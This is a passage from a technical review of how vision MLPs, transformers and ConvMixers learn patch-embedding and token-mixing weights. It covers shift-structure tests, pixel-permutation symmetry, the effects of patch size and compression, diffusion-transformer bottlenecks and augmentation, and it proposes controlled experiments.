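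A ring of four patches shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each patch receives twice its own value plus the values of its two neighbours. The matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&1\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

ResMLP would store this matrix directly, and its pictures would show a small local pattern that shifts from row to row. The same matrix is also a sum of three products:

$$A=u_1u_1^\top+u_2u_2^\top+u_3u_3^\top$$

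$$u_1=(1,1,1,1),\quad u_2=(1,0,-1,0),\quad u_3=(0,1,0,-1)$$

A Mixer can use these patterns as both the input and output weights of its hidden units. If each pattern has an opposite partner, the pair passes the signal through the GELU unchanged, so six hidden units with weights $\pm u_1$, $\pm u_2$ and $\pm u_3$ have exactly the same effect as $A$. Pictures of these weights would show pairs of waves with opposite phase that span the ring, with no local patterns.

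The patterns are the waves from the earlier calculation of principal components, and the construction works for any convolution on a ring. Mixer-B/16 has 384 hidden units, which form 192 pairs, almost enough to reproduce any 196×196 matrix in this way. The construction means that units spanning the whole image are compatible with a local convolution, so the published pictures cannot show that the two networks compute different things. It doesn't prove that the trained Mixer performs a local convolution.

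**Comparing maps from input to output.** A fairer comparison would use, for both networks, the effect of each input patch on each output patch. In ResMLP this is $A$, apart from the scale of each channel. In Mixer, it depends on the image because of the GELU. If $z$ is the normalised input of one channel and $b_1$ contains the hidden units' constants, small changes in $z$ change the result of token mixing by the matrix

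$$J(z)=W_2\,\mathrm{Diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1z+b_1)\big)\,W_1$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the GELU. Averaging over many images and channels gives

$$\bar J=W_2\,\mathrm{Diag}(\bar d)\,W_1$$

where $\bar d$ contains the average slope for each hidden unit. Someone who has the weights only needs to measure these 384 slopes. Row $i$ of $\bar J$ belongs to output patch $i$ and can go next to row $i$ of ResMLP's matrix. If all inputs to the GELU are close to zero, the slopes are all about one half, and $\tfrac12W_2W_1$ is a good approximation that needs no images.

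Both networks also add each patch's original value to the result, which the comparison can leave out if it does so for both. The models should also be trained on the same data, unlike those in the main figures, where the Mixer was trained on JFT-300M and the ResMLP on ImageNet. For gMLP, the rows of $W$ refer to the right positions, but they describe the gating signal, not the change in the patch.

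Wang, Cai and Peng (2023), in *X-MLP*, did compute a map from input to output for a related network. X-MLP has no patches. One matrix $W^1$ mixes the pixels within each row of the image, and then another matrix $W^2$ mixes them within each column. The basic version has no nonlinear function in between, so the weight from pixel $(a,b)$ to pixel $(i,j)$ is exactly

$$W'_{a,b,i,j}=W^2_{i,a}\,W^1_{j,b}$$

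Wang and colleagues used these combined weights to show that distant pixels influence each other. However, the architecture limits the shapes the weights can form, because the picture for each output pixel is a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal one. This allows crosses and checkerboards but rules out a single diagonal stripe.

### A test for shift structure

Touvron and colleagues, and Liu, Dai and colleagues, judged by eye that rows were shifted copies of each other. A short calculation can measure this by finding the Toeplitz matrix closest to the trained one and computing how much of the trained matrix's energy it explains.

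*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) writes a Toeplitz matrix as a weighted sum of shift matrices, each of which has ones along a single diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since no two of these diagonals overlap, the best weight for each one is simply the average of the trained weights on it. For example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\1&3&1\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

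The main diagonal of $A$ averages $(4+2+3)/3=3$, the diagonals next to it average 1, and the corners are 0. The energy of $A$ is 33 and that of $T$ is 31, so shift structure explains 31/33, or 94%, of the energy. The remaining 2 is the energy of $A - T$.

Noise also gets a positive score, because averaging preserves some of its energy. The expected share for Gaussian noise is the number of diagonals divided by the number of weights. For a 3×3 matrix this is 5/9, or 56%, so a score of 94% is only 38 percentage points above what noise would be expected to get.

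**Two dimensions.** Patches lie on a grid, and numbering them row by row hides part of their arrangement. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) gives the example of a 2×2 filter on a 3×3 image. Written as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pixel, the convolution is

$$\begin{pmatrix}k_1&k_2&0&k_3&k_4&0&0&0&0\\0&k_1&k_2&0&k_3&k_4&0&0&0\\0&0&0&k_1&k_2&0&k_3&k_4&0\\0&0&0&0&k_1&k_2&0&k_3&k_4\end{pmatrix}$$

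The weights shift one place to the right between the top two rows, but two places between the middle two, because the filter moves to the next line of the image there. The full matrix is therefore not Toeplitz, even though it comes from a perfect convolution.

*Learning Compressed Transforms with Low Displacement Rank* (2018) describes a practical case of this problem. A layer with a one-dimensional Toeplitz-like structure, trained on flattened 28×28 images, could not capture the two-dimensional structure of its input. A layer with a more flexible structure learned weights that repeated every 28 positions.

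The test should therefore average over pairs of patches with the same horizontal and vertical offset. With $A_{(r,s),(r',s')}$ as the weight from the patch in row $r'$ and column $s'$ to the patch in row $r$ and column $s$, the average for an offset of $u$ rows and $v$ columns is

$$k_{u,v}=\frac{1}{n_{u,v}}\sum_{r,s}A_{(r,s),(r+u,s+v)},\qquad n_{u,v}=(14-|u|)(14-|v|)$$

where the sum includes only pairs that lie inside the grid. The share of energy that shift structure explains is

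$$\frac{\sum_{u,v}n_{u,v}\,k_{u,v}^2}{\sum_{i,j}A_{i,j}^2}$$

There are $27\times27=729$ offsets and 38,416 weights, so noise would score only 1.9% on average. The values $k_{u,v}$ also form a 27×27 picture of the convolution kernel closest to the matrix.

If every patch in a layer copies its right neighbour, the two-dimensional test gives 100%, because it covers only the grid's $14\times13=182$ such pairs. The one-dimensional test also includes the 13 pairs in which the last patch of one row precedes the first patch of the next. These pairs have a weight of zero, so the average falls to 182/195 and the score to 93%.

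Ding and colleagues provide a way to check the code. They turn any convolution into its matrix by applying it to images that are zero except for a single 1, with one image for each position. If the convolution pads the image with zeros, its matrix must score exactly 100%.

A matrix with the same spike for every patch and nothing else gets the maximum score without resembling a useful local filter, so the last layers of ResMLP could score high for their spikes alone. Setting the main diagonal to zero before scoring removes this effect. In the 3×3 example, the remaining weights then fit perfectly, because all of the mismatch was on the diagonal.

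The other is a matrix in which all weights are equal, which averages the image. A suitable control is to set the diagonal to zero and then shuffle the rows, which keeps each row's pattern but assigns it to the wrong output patch. If the score barely drops, the rows were similar without being shifted copies.

Large offsets can also inflate the score. Only one pair of patches has an offset of 13 rows down and 13 columns to the right, so the average for that offset always matches its single weight perfectly. Limiting the test to offsets of at most four patches in each direction leaves 81 offsets and 11,236 weights, and lowers the score for noise to 0.7%.

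This test applies directly to ResMLP's $A$ and gMLP's $W$, since each row belongs to an output patch. For Mixer, the test applies to $\bar J$. Averaging the weights of $W_1$ by offset would be meaningless, because its hidden units have no positions from which to measure offsets.

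## Separating the effects of architecture, patch size and model size

Reordering the pixels of every patch, and the embedding weights to match, leaves a finished network's output unchanged. The same symmetry holds during training.

### Reordering pixels during training

Let $W$ be the embedding matrix with one filter per row, $x$ a patch, and $\delta$ the gradient of the training loss with respect to the token $Wx$. The patch then contributes $\delta x^\top$ to the gradient of $W$. Now reorder the pixels with a permutation matrix $P$, so that the network receives $x'=Px$, and start from the reordered weights $W'=WP^\top$. The token is the same as before:

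$$W'x'=WP^\top P\,x=Wx$$

The rest of the network therefore computes the same loss and the same $\delta$, and the new gradient is

$$\delta\,x'^\top=(\delta\,x^\top)P^\top$$

Shuffling the pixels of every patch in the same way reorders the columns of the first-layer gradient. Adam treats each weight separately, weight decay shrinks every weight by the same factor, and gradient clipping depends only on the total size of the gradient. None of these steps depends on pixel order, so if the starting weights of the shuffled and unshuffled runs differ only by the shuffle, the trained weights will too. Independent random starting weights are equally likely in any order, so a network trained on shuffled patches should learn the same kinds of filters, with their pixels shuffled.

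Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved symmetries of this kind for fully connected networks. The results for inputs match those for the token axes. Adam is unaffected by reordering and sign flips, and plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights is unaffected by any rotation. Only Newton's method, started from zero, is unaffected by every invertible linear change.

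They also showed that this indifference can increase the number of training examples a network needs. In one task, the label depends on whether the first or the second half of $d$ random inputs has more energy. A convolutional network can learn this task from a number of examples that does not grow with $d$, while a fully connected network whose training has the rotation symmetry needs on the order of $d^2$ examples.

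The shuffling test on JFT-300M is consistent with the argument. Tolstikhin and colleagues got identical accuracy curves for Mixer-B/16 with and without shuffling inside the patch grid. Scattering the pixels over the whole image did hurt the Mixer, because it breaks the symmetry that lets every patch share the same filters. Adjacent pixels in one shuffled patch may come from opposite corners of the original image, and the same two positions in the next patch hold a different pair.

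Tolstikhin and colleagues compared accuracies in this test, not filters. The prediction about filters relies on the symmetry argument, which holds exactly for any embedding whose initial weights are independent and identically distributed.

Vision transformers behave in a similar way:

- In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), shuffling blocks of CIFAR-100 images made no difference to a transformer whose small patches stayed intact. Two convolutional networks were very sensitive to it.
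- *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes swapping pixels across patch borders in ImageNet photographs. With 25,000 swapped pairs, which is nearly every pixel of a 224-pixel image if no pixel moves twice, ViT-B lost 25.2% accuracy. Removing its position vectors cost only 1.6%. Swaps over longer distances did more damage.
- *Perceiver* (2021) reports that global shuffling hurt both ViT and ResNet-50, but ViT less. The paper suggests that ViT's larger first-layer window and its lack of later convolutions explain the difference, without testing them separately.

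Convolutional networks depend on pixel order even for very simple images. In *Position* (2025), shuffling the pixels of every handwritten digit image in the same way raised a ResNet-50's test error from 2.2% to 6.0%.

A model can also learn from training how the patches are arranged. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT learns more similar position vectors for patches that are closer together, and similar vectors for patches in the same row or column.

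### Mixer's embedding filters at 16 and 32 pixels

Mixer's patch-embedding filters differ with patch size, which suggests that they don't depend only on the photographs used for training. Tolstikhin and colleagues report that 32-pixel patches gave Gabor-like, low-frequency filters at all model sizes, while 16-pixel patches gave no such structure. Their pictures show the filters of Mixer-B/32 and Mixer-B/16, both trained on JFT-300M. Most of the B/16 filters have high frequencies and no clear pattern.

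This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the literature. Both models have 12 layers and 768 channels, trained for seven passes with the same learning rate and weight decay, and had only random crops and flips as augmentation. But changing the patch width also changes other things:

| | Mixer-B/32 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per image | 49 | 196 |
| Inputs per embedding filter | 3,072 | 768 |
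| Weights in the embedding | 2.36 million | 0.59 million |
| Weights per token-mixing unit | 49 | 196 |
| ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning | 75.5% | 80.0% |

The size at which the filters are printed cannot explain why those of B/32 look coarser. Stripes of a given width in pixels repeat twice as often across a 32-pixel patch as across a 16-pixel one, so at equal print size they would look finer in B/32.

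The rough B/16 filters are also unlikely to be noise left over from the random initial weights. With 4,096 images per step, seven passes through 300 million images take about 510,000 steps. If Tolstikhin and colleagues used the decoupled weight decay that is common with Adam, the decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights by a factor of roughly ten billion at their settings. Training must have produced or maintained the high-frequency patterns, though some of them could still be noise from the random choice of images at each step.

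B/16 had less orderly filters and was more accurate. This is weak evidence about the filters' effect on accuracy, because B/16 also uses more computation per image.

**Model size.** The three sizes available with both patch widths range from Mixer-S, with 8 layers and 512 channels, to Mixer-L, with 24 layers, 1,024 channels and about eleven times as many parameters. If the pattern holds at every size, as Tolstikhin and colleagues state, patch width matters much more than model size over this range. However, they show pictures only for the Base models and describe the structure as present or absent, so they could have missed a gradual effect of size. The learning rate and the number of training passes also differ between some sizes.

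### ConvMixer's filters at 7 and 14 pixels

The filters of ConvMixer, a related convolutional network, do not depend on patch size the way Mixer's do. According to *Patches Are All You Need?*, ConvMixer's filters are more structured than Mixer's, and those for 7-pixel patches look like a downsampled version of those for 14-pixel patches.

The two ConvMixers differ in more than patch size. The 7-pixel model has 32 layers and 768 channels, uses ReLU and was trained for 300 epochs. The 14-pixel model has 20 layers, uses GELU and was trained for 150 epochs. Its width is either 1,024 or 1,536 channels, because the paper's caption and text give different values. The two models' filters are similar despite these differences, which suggests that the result is robust, but another difference could have cancelled a real effect of patch size.

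The whole pattern shrinks with the patch, so a 7-pixel filter resembles a downsampled 14-pixel filter. If the photographs alone fixed the width of the stripes in pixels, the smaller filter should look like a piece cut out of the larger one. The pattern may scale with the patch because photographs have similar statistics at different magnifications, so that no particular stripe width stands out and the patch size determines the width.

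ConvMixer does not directly contradict the Mixer result. The two models share no patch width, and ConvMixer was trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation. It also applies a nonlinear function and batch normalisation right after the embedding, and its later layers are convolutions. Any of these could explain the different results.

ConvMixer's filters are also a poor guide to its accuracy. Increasing the patch size from 7 to 14 pixels, with everything else equal, lowered the 1,536-channel model's accuracy from 81.4% to 78.9%. The paper says it is unclear why this happens when the filters look so similar.

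### Does compression force smooth filters?

An attractive explanation for the Mixer result is compression. Mixer-B/32 has to describe 3,072 numbers with 768, so it must leave something out, and fine detail is the cheapest thing to lose because it carries little of the variation in photographs. Mixer-B/16 has 768 outputs for 768 inputs and can keep everything. Tolstikhin and colleagues did not test this explanation. The dimensions of the published models allow a rough check:

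| Model | Inputs | Outputs | Outputs per input | Structured filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/32 | 3,072 | 512 | 0.17 | yes, stated |
| Mixer-B/32 | 3,072 | 768 | 0.25 | yes, pictured |
| Mixer-L/32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 0.33 | yes, stated |
| Mixer-S/16 | 768 | 512 | 0.67 | no, stated |
| Mixer-B/16 | 768 | 768 | 1 | mostly no, pictured |
| Mixer-L/16 | 768 | 1,024 | 1.33 | no, stated |
| ConvMixer, 14-pixel patches | 588 | 1,024 or 1,536 | 1.7 or 2.6 | many, pictured |
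| ConvMixer, 7-pixel patches | 147 | 768 | 5.2 | many, pictured |

Compressing the input patches is neither necessary nor sufficient for structured first-layer filters. ConvMixer with 7-pixel patches has structured filters even though it expands its input fivefold, and Mixer-S/16 compresses its patches but has filters without structure. This inference relies on visual judgments of structure from separate papers.

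The Mixer results are still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, that structured filters may require strong compression. All Mixers with at most one output per three inputs have structured filters, and none with at least two outputs per three inputs do. But every strongly compressing Mixer also uses 32-pixel patches. Separating the effects of compression and patch size would require adding a Mixer that compresses 16-pixel patches to about 200 numbers.

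Compression can explain why filters are smooth, but not why they form stripes that fade out at the sides. Suppose Mixer-B/32 divided its 768 outputs evenly among the three colours and kept the coarsest cosine patterns. It could keep 256 patterns per colour, with wavelengths down to about 4 pixels. A random mixture of these patterns is smooth, with a correlation of about 0.65 between neighbouring weights, but it looks like blurred noise.

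### Low-rank embeddings in diffusion transformers

Work on image generation since late 2025 has varied compression directly. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network receives a mixture

$$z_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$$

of a clean image $x$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. It can learn to predict the clean image, the noise, or the velocity $v=x-\epsilon$. Each can be calculated from any other, given $z_t$ and $t$.

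Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, trained plain vision transformers to do this on raw pixels. In their Base model, a 16-pixel patch and a token each have 768 numbers. They replaced the embedding with two linear layers, one that reduces the patch to $d'$ numbers and one that expands the result to 768. With no nonlinear function between them, the two layers still act as a single embedding matrix, but its rank is at most $d'$. All 768 filters are therefore mixtures of only $d'$ patterns.

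Li and He measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones; lower is better. For a model that predicts clean images, bottlenecks from 32 to 512 dimensions lowered the FID from 8.6 by up to about 1.3. The model still worked with $d'=16$. A later model reduced each 64×64-pixel patch from 12,288 numbers to 128 and still worked well.

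Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, explains why the prediction target matters. An embedding of rank $m$ discards $D-m$ directions of a patch with $D$ numbers. The noise in those directions is independent of everything the network receives, so no later layer can recover it, and the expected squared error is at least

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2\ \ge\ D-m$$

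With $D=768$ and $m=128$, the error is at least 640, while always guessing zero would give 768. The same lower bound applies to velocity. It does not apply to clean images if they vary in at most $m$ directions and the embedding keeps those directions apart. In Kim's experiments, the noise-prediction error came close to this bound under strong compression.

Other groups have adopted the bottleneck. *JVT* (2026) uses it for blocks of video, and *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026) extends it from the embedding to the first transformer layers.

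These results show that a strongly compressing embedding can be harmless or even useful. They do not show that compression is what makes an embedding favour coarse patterns. The best evidence on that point comes from embeddings with no bottleneck. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, computed the principal components $u_i$ of clean 16-pixel patches and measured how strongly the embedding passes on each one:

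$$g_i=\|W u_i\|^2$$

The components run from coarse to fine, and just 8 of the 768 account for 90% of the variance in clean patches. Liang and colleagues compared the share of the total gain that goes to the strongest and the weakest third:

| Embedding of 16-pixel patches | Strongest 256 components | Weakest 256 components |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gain for all | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Plain transformer, predicts clean images | 95.3% | 0.2% |
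| Plain transformer, predicts velocity | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| Four networks with a separate path for fine detail, predict velocity | 86.5% to 98.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

The embeddings in both plain transformers map 768 numbers to 768, so their dimensions do not cause the difference. An embedding of this size is large enough to preserve all of its input, but it became highly selective when the rest of the network did not need fine detail, and stayed broad when the network had to reproduce the noise. The networks in the last row also predict velocity, but they can send the noise around the main transformer, and their embeddings are selective.

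Mixer-B/16 also has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, but its filters are mostly high-frequency. A plausible but untested explanation is that Mixer classifies clean photographs, whose fine components are weak but accurate. An embedding with spare outputs loses nothing by keeping these components, whereas in a noisy image they contain little besides noise, so passing them on does harm.

Liang and colleagues also removed the dominance of coarse patterns from the data by rescaling the components of each patch to equal variance, a step called whitening. They then trained a clean-image model on the whitened data. Whitening is invertible, so it loses no information, but the FID rose from 10.2 to 133. The embedding became almost unselective, with 90% of its energy spread over 647 components, compared with 192 in the ordinary model.

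The symmetry argument does not extend to whitening. A linear embedding could undo whitening just as it can undo a reordering of pixels, but whitening stretches some directions more than others, which affects training with both Adam and plain gradient descent. Each row of the gradient $\delta x^\top$ is a multiple of the patch, so directions in which patches vary strongly also tend to receive large updates. In photographs these directions are smooth, so smooth filters can emerge without any information about which pixels are neighbours. However, the test does not isolate the effect on the embedding, because whitening also changed the images that the network had to predict.

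Like other measurements of the filters as a group, these gains and ranks cannot identify Gabor filters.

### DeiT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16: a faulty comparison

The published pictures of DeiT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 look like a natural test of architecture. Both networks have 16-pixel patches, 768 channels and 12 layers. DeiT's filters look smooth and Gabor-like, and most of Mixer's do not. It is tempting to conclude that self-attention produces edge detectors and token mixing does not, but almost everything else differs as well:

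| | DeiT-B/16 picture | Mixer-B/16 picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing between patches | self-attention | token-mixing MLP |
| Training images | ImageNet, 1.3 million | JFT-300M, 300 million |
| Passes through the data | 300 | 7 |
| Images seen in total | about 0.4 billion | about 2.1 billion |
| Augmentation | heavy | crops and flips |
| Filters on display | embedding multiplied into attention weights | raw embedding |

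Any of the factors in the table could account for the difference, alone or in combination. The last row is enough to make the comparison unreliable, because the same network's filters can look structured in one display and noisy in another.

Training differences can also outweigh architectural ones. Nordström et al. rebuilt two vision transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT III, so that rotating or mirroring an image has a predictable effect on the features. The embedding components still differed visibly between the two training methods, as in the standard versions.

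Tolstikhin and colleagues list a more closely matched pair, a Mixer-B/16 and a ViT-B/16 that were both trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with extra regularisation and reached 76.4% and 79.7% accuracy, respectively. However, their embedding pictures show only models trained on JFT-300M.

### A controlled experiment

An experiment that separates these causes has to vary patch width and compression independently. This takes a lot of computation with colour images, because a complete embedding of 32-pixel patches needs 3,072 channels. A greyscale 32-pixel patch has only 1,024 inputs, so a network with 1,024 channels can keep all of them. Greyscale filters cannot contain colour blobs, which is acceptable because the disagreement is about stripes.

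Li and He's pair of linear layers can then set the rank of the embedding without changing the number of channels:

| | Full rank | Quarter rank |
|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches, 256 inputs | 256 | 64 |
| 32-pixel patches, 1,024 inputs | 1,024 | 256 |

All four versions should use the pair of layers, even at full rank, because training two linear layers differs from training one. Structure should appear in the right-hand column for both patch widths if compression produces it, and in the lower row at both ranks if patch width does. Two of the versions have rank 256, so the table also separates the effect of the absolute number of patterns from the effect of the proportion kept.

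At a fixed image size, enlarging the patches also reduces their number. To keep the number at 196, an additional version should enlarge the photographs from 224 to 448 pixels and use 32-pixel patches. Each patch would then show the same part of the scene as a 16-pixel patch in the original. Li and He also scaled patches with image size, though they used real high-resolution images rather than enlarged ones, and the FID rose only from 4.4 at 256 pixels to 4.8 at 1,024.

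To isolate the effect of architecture, each of the four versions should be trained as a ViT, a Mixer and a ConvMixer, with the same images, augmentation, number of steps and tuning effort. ConvMixer applies a nonlinear function and normalisation after the embedding and Mixer does not, so ConvMixer should also be trained without these two steps, and Mixer with them. Otherwise their effect could be mistaken for an effect of convolution.

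**Model size.** Depth can vary independently. Changing the width normally changes the compression too, but the bottleneck can keep the rank constant as the number of channels grows.

The share of filter energy at wavelengths of 8 pixels or more can be calculated from $W^\top W$, so it does not depend on the choice of token axes. White noise has a baseline share of 9.8% in a 16-pixel window and 7.9% in a 32-pixel one. Gabor fits to individual filters are meaningful only for Mixer and ConvMixer, whose axes are fixed. As a control, these fits need to be compared with fits to smooth random filters that have the same spectrum.

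Every version needs several complete training runs from different random starting weights. The 1,024 filters of one network train together on the same sequence of images, so they are not independent observations. The unit of comparison is therefore the run, with one average per run. Repeating only the fine-tuning is not enough, because every fine-tuned copy starts from the same embedding. Tolstikhin and colleagues averaged accuracies over three fine-tuning runs but report no repeated training for their filter pictures.

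Three runs per version are too few for a test that makes no assumptions about the distribution of the scores. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.1. With five runs in each group, the number of ways rises to 252 and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.008. Training four versions of each of the three architectures with five seeds takes 60 runs, not counting the additional versions.

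One more set of runs should apply one fixed shuffle to the pixels inside every patch. Reversing the shuffle in the weights should then give the same scores as the ordinary runs, apart from variation between seeds. If it doesn't, the code has introduced information about which pixels are neighbours, for example through starting weights that are not independent or an augmentation applied after the shuffle.

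## Separating the effects of training data, augmentation and objective

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer-B/16 on ImageNet, on ImageNet-21k (a superset with 14 million photographs in about 21,000 categories) and on JFT-300M, and they show the first two token-mixing layers of all three models. They remark that the ImageNet and ImageNet-21k runs used heavy augmentation and that this strongly influences the structure of the units, but they do not say in which direction and give no measurements.

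### Mixer-B/16 on three datasets

The runs differ in much more than the photographs:

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.3 million | 14 million | 300 million |
| Passes through the data | 300 | 300 | 7 |
| Training steps | about 95,000 | about 1 million | about 510,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| RandAugment strength | 15 | 10 | not used |
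| Mixup strength | 0.5 | 0.2 | not used |
| Stochastic depth | 0.1 | 0.1 | not used |
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.4% | 80.6% | 80.0% |

RandAugment applies random distortions such as rotations, shears and colour changes. Mixup blends two images and their labels. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training. All three runs also used random crops and flips.

Some of these differences probably matter little. With decoupled weight decay, which is common with Adam, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the weight decay. At the peak learning rate, this is 0.0001 for the ImageNet runs and 0.00009 for JFT-300M, so the threefold difference in weight decay nearly disappears. Stochastic depth is also an unlikely direct cause, because the probability of skipping rises from zero at the first MLP to 10% at the last, and the pictures show only the first two token-mixing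 layers.

The comparison between the models trained on ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M is the closest thing to a test of augmentation. The two models are about equally accurate, and their training lengths differ only by a factor of two in steps. But the ImageNet-21k model was trained on each image 300 times and the JFT-300M model only seven times, and this repetition could also affect the weights. Tolstikhin and colleagues searched over settings that included no RandAugment and no mixup, so they may have seen the weights of models trained that way, but they published no pair of weight pictures that differ only in augmentation.

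### How shifted images could smooth a filter

Graham and colleagues make a more specific proposal about how augmentation affects the patch embedding, rather than the token-mixing weights. They attribute smooth filters in convolutional networks to overlapping windows, which give nearby weights similar gradients. A vision transformer's patches do not overlap, so they suggest that augmentation smooths its filters by presenting the same image again, slightly shifted. They call this explanation likely but did not test it.

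The part about overlap is easy to check in one dimension. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a filter's output at position $i$, which serves as an error signal. For stride $s$, the gradient of the weight at place $a$ in the filter is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial V_a}=\sum_i\delta_i\,x_{si+a}$$

For the weight one stride further along it is, apart from the borders,

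$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial V_{a+s}}=\sum_i\delta_i\,x_{s(i+1)+a}=\sum_i\delta_{i-1}\,x_{si+a}$$

The two gradients are similar if neighbouring positions have similar error signals. However, this argument applies to weights that are one stride apart. In AlexNet the stride is four pixels, so overlap alone does not explain why directly adjacent weights are similar. In a patch embedding the stride equals the filter width, so the argument does not apply to any two weights in a filter.

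The argument about shifted images has three steps:

1. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, a patch $x$ changes a filter by $-\eta\,\delta\,x$. The filter therefore accumulates weighted copies of the patches.
2. If the image returns one pixel further to the left, the same filter receives the shifted patch $x'$ and changes by $-\eta\,\delta'x'$.
3. If the error signal is the same both times, the total change is $-\eta\,\delta\,(x+x')$, which is proportional to the average of the patch and its shifted copy, and therefore blurred.

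In a strip of pixels that alternates between 4 and 2, the first patch is $(4,2,4,2)$ and the patch shifted by one pixel is $(2,4,2,4)$. Their sum is $(6,6,6,6)$, so the fine stripes cancel and the average brightness remains. In general, adding a copy shifted by one pixel multiplies the amplitude of a wave of wavelength $\Lambda$ by $2\cos(\pi/\Lambda)$. This factor is 0 for a wavelength of 2 pixels, 1.41 for 4 pixels and 1.96 for 16 pixels.

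Step 3 is the weak point, because the error signal could change sign between the two showings. The patches would then subtract and leave $(2,-2,2,-2)$, so the stripes would survive and the average brightness would cancel. This is plausible for filters with fine stripes, because a shift of half a wavelength reverses their response, and the error signal may reverse with it. Shifted images therefore favour smooth filters only if the rest of the network responds to both versions in the same way.

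### Photographs already contain shifted copies

A more basic objection is that a patch embedding receives shifted patterns even without augmentation. Every photograph supplies 196 patches to the same filters, and the patch grid cuts edges and textures at arbitrary places. One pass through ImageNet provides about 250 million patches. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) lists two defining characteristics of natural images: their statistics stay the same when the image shifts, and the dependence between pixels fades with distance.

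Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also similar, so a single patch changes adjacent weights by similar amounts, which makes the update smooth even without overlap or a shifted copy. If pixels have variance $\sigma^2$ and adjacent ones have correlation $\rho$, their average squared difference is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. For an illustrative correlation of 0.95, this is $0.1\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for independent pixels. The whitening experiment by Liang and colleagues fits this explanation, since the embedding of their diffusion transformer lost its preference for coarse patterns when whitening removed these correlations from the training patches.

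The objection does not rule out an effect of augmentation. A shifted copy of a photograph has the same label, so its error signals are likely to be similar to those of the original, as step 3 requires. A similar edge in a different photograph may come with a quite different error signal.

Mixer-B/16 and Mixer-B/32 were trained with the same random crops, but only B/32 learned smooth embedding filters. This is evidence that augmentation alone is not enough to produce them. However, the crops also varied in size, so the networks rarely received two versions of an image that differed only by a slight shift.

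A direct test could train one model on images shifted by multiples of the patch width and another on images shifted by arbitrary numbers of pixels. With 16-pixel patches, shifting an image by a multiple of 16 pixels moves the patches to new positions without changing their content, except at the image borders. If Graham and colleagues are right, only the arbitrary shifts should make the filters smoother.

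### Fractals instead of photographs

Nakashima, Kataoka and colleagues (2021) tested whether the training images have to be photographs. In *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?*, they trained DeiT on FractalDB-1k, a set of one million computer-generated fractals in 1,000 categories. Each category corresponds to one set of parameters in a formula, and the network has to recognise the category. The images contain no backgrounds or scenes.

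Nakashima and colleagues compared the fractal-trained embedding filters with those of a DeiT trained on ImageNet and found them similar. The fractal-trained filters tended to spread over a wider area, while the ImageNet filters seemed to concentrate near the centre of the patch. In their conclusion, they describe the two sets as different, so whether they are similar is evidently a matter of judgement.

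They displayed principal components, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did, so the similarity is weak evidence about individual filters. The result does suggest that a model can learn orderly components without training on photographs. Fractals share some statistics with photographs, including edges and detail at many scales, so we cannot tell from this comparison which statistics matter.

Pre-training on fractals also helped the network classify real images. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the fractal-trained model reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the model pre-trained on ImageNet and 78.3% for a model trained only on CIFAR-10.

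### Plain MLPs on whole images

Augmentation should have a larger effect in a network that does not divide images into patches, because such a network has no shared filter to receive 196 pieces of each photograph. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained networks of this kind. They reduced images to 64×64 pixels, flattened them into lists of 12,288 numbers and mapped each list to $m$ numbers with a single matrix. Each row of this matrix is a filter as large as the image. Six or twelve blocks follow, of the form

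$$z\leftarrow z+W^c\,\sigma\big(W^e\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)\big)$$

where $W^e$ expands $z$ to four times its width, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W^c$ reduces the result to the original width. With widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, the models have between 9 million and 124 million parameters.

For pre-training, Bachmann and colleagues used a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k with about 12 million images in 11,000 categories, and up to 800 passes. Augmentation consisted of random flips, random crops and mixup. They drew 25 first-layer filters from each of several models and found two effects:

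- In models trained with augmentation, the filters became more structured and more local as the number of training images grew.
- In a model trained on all of ImageNet-21k without augmentation, the filters remained largely unstructured and showed no locality.

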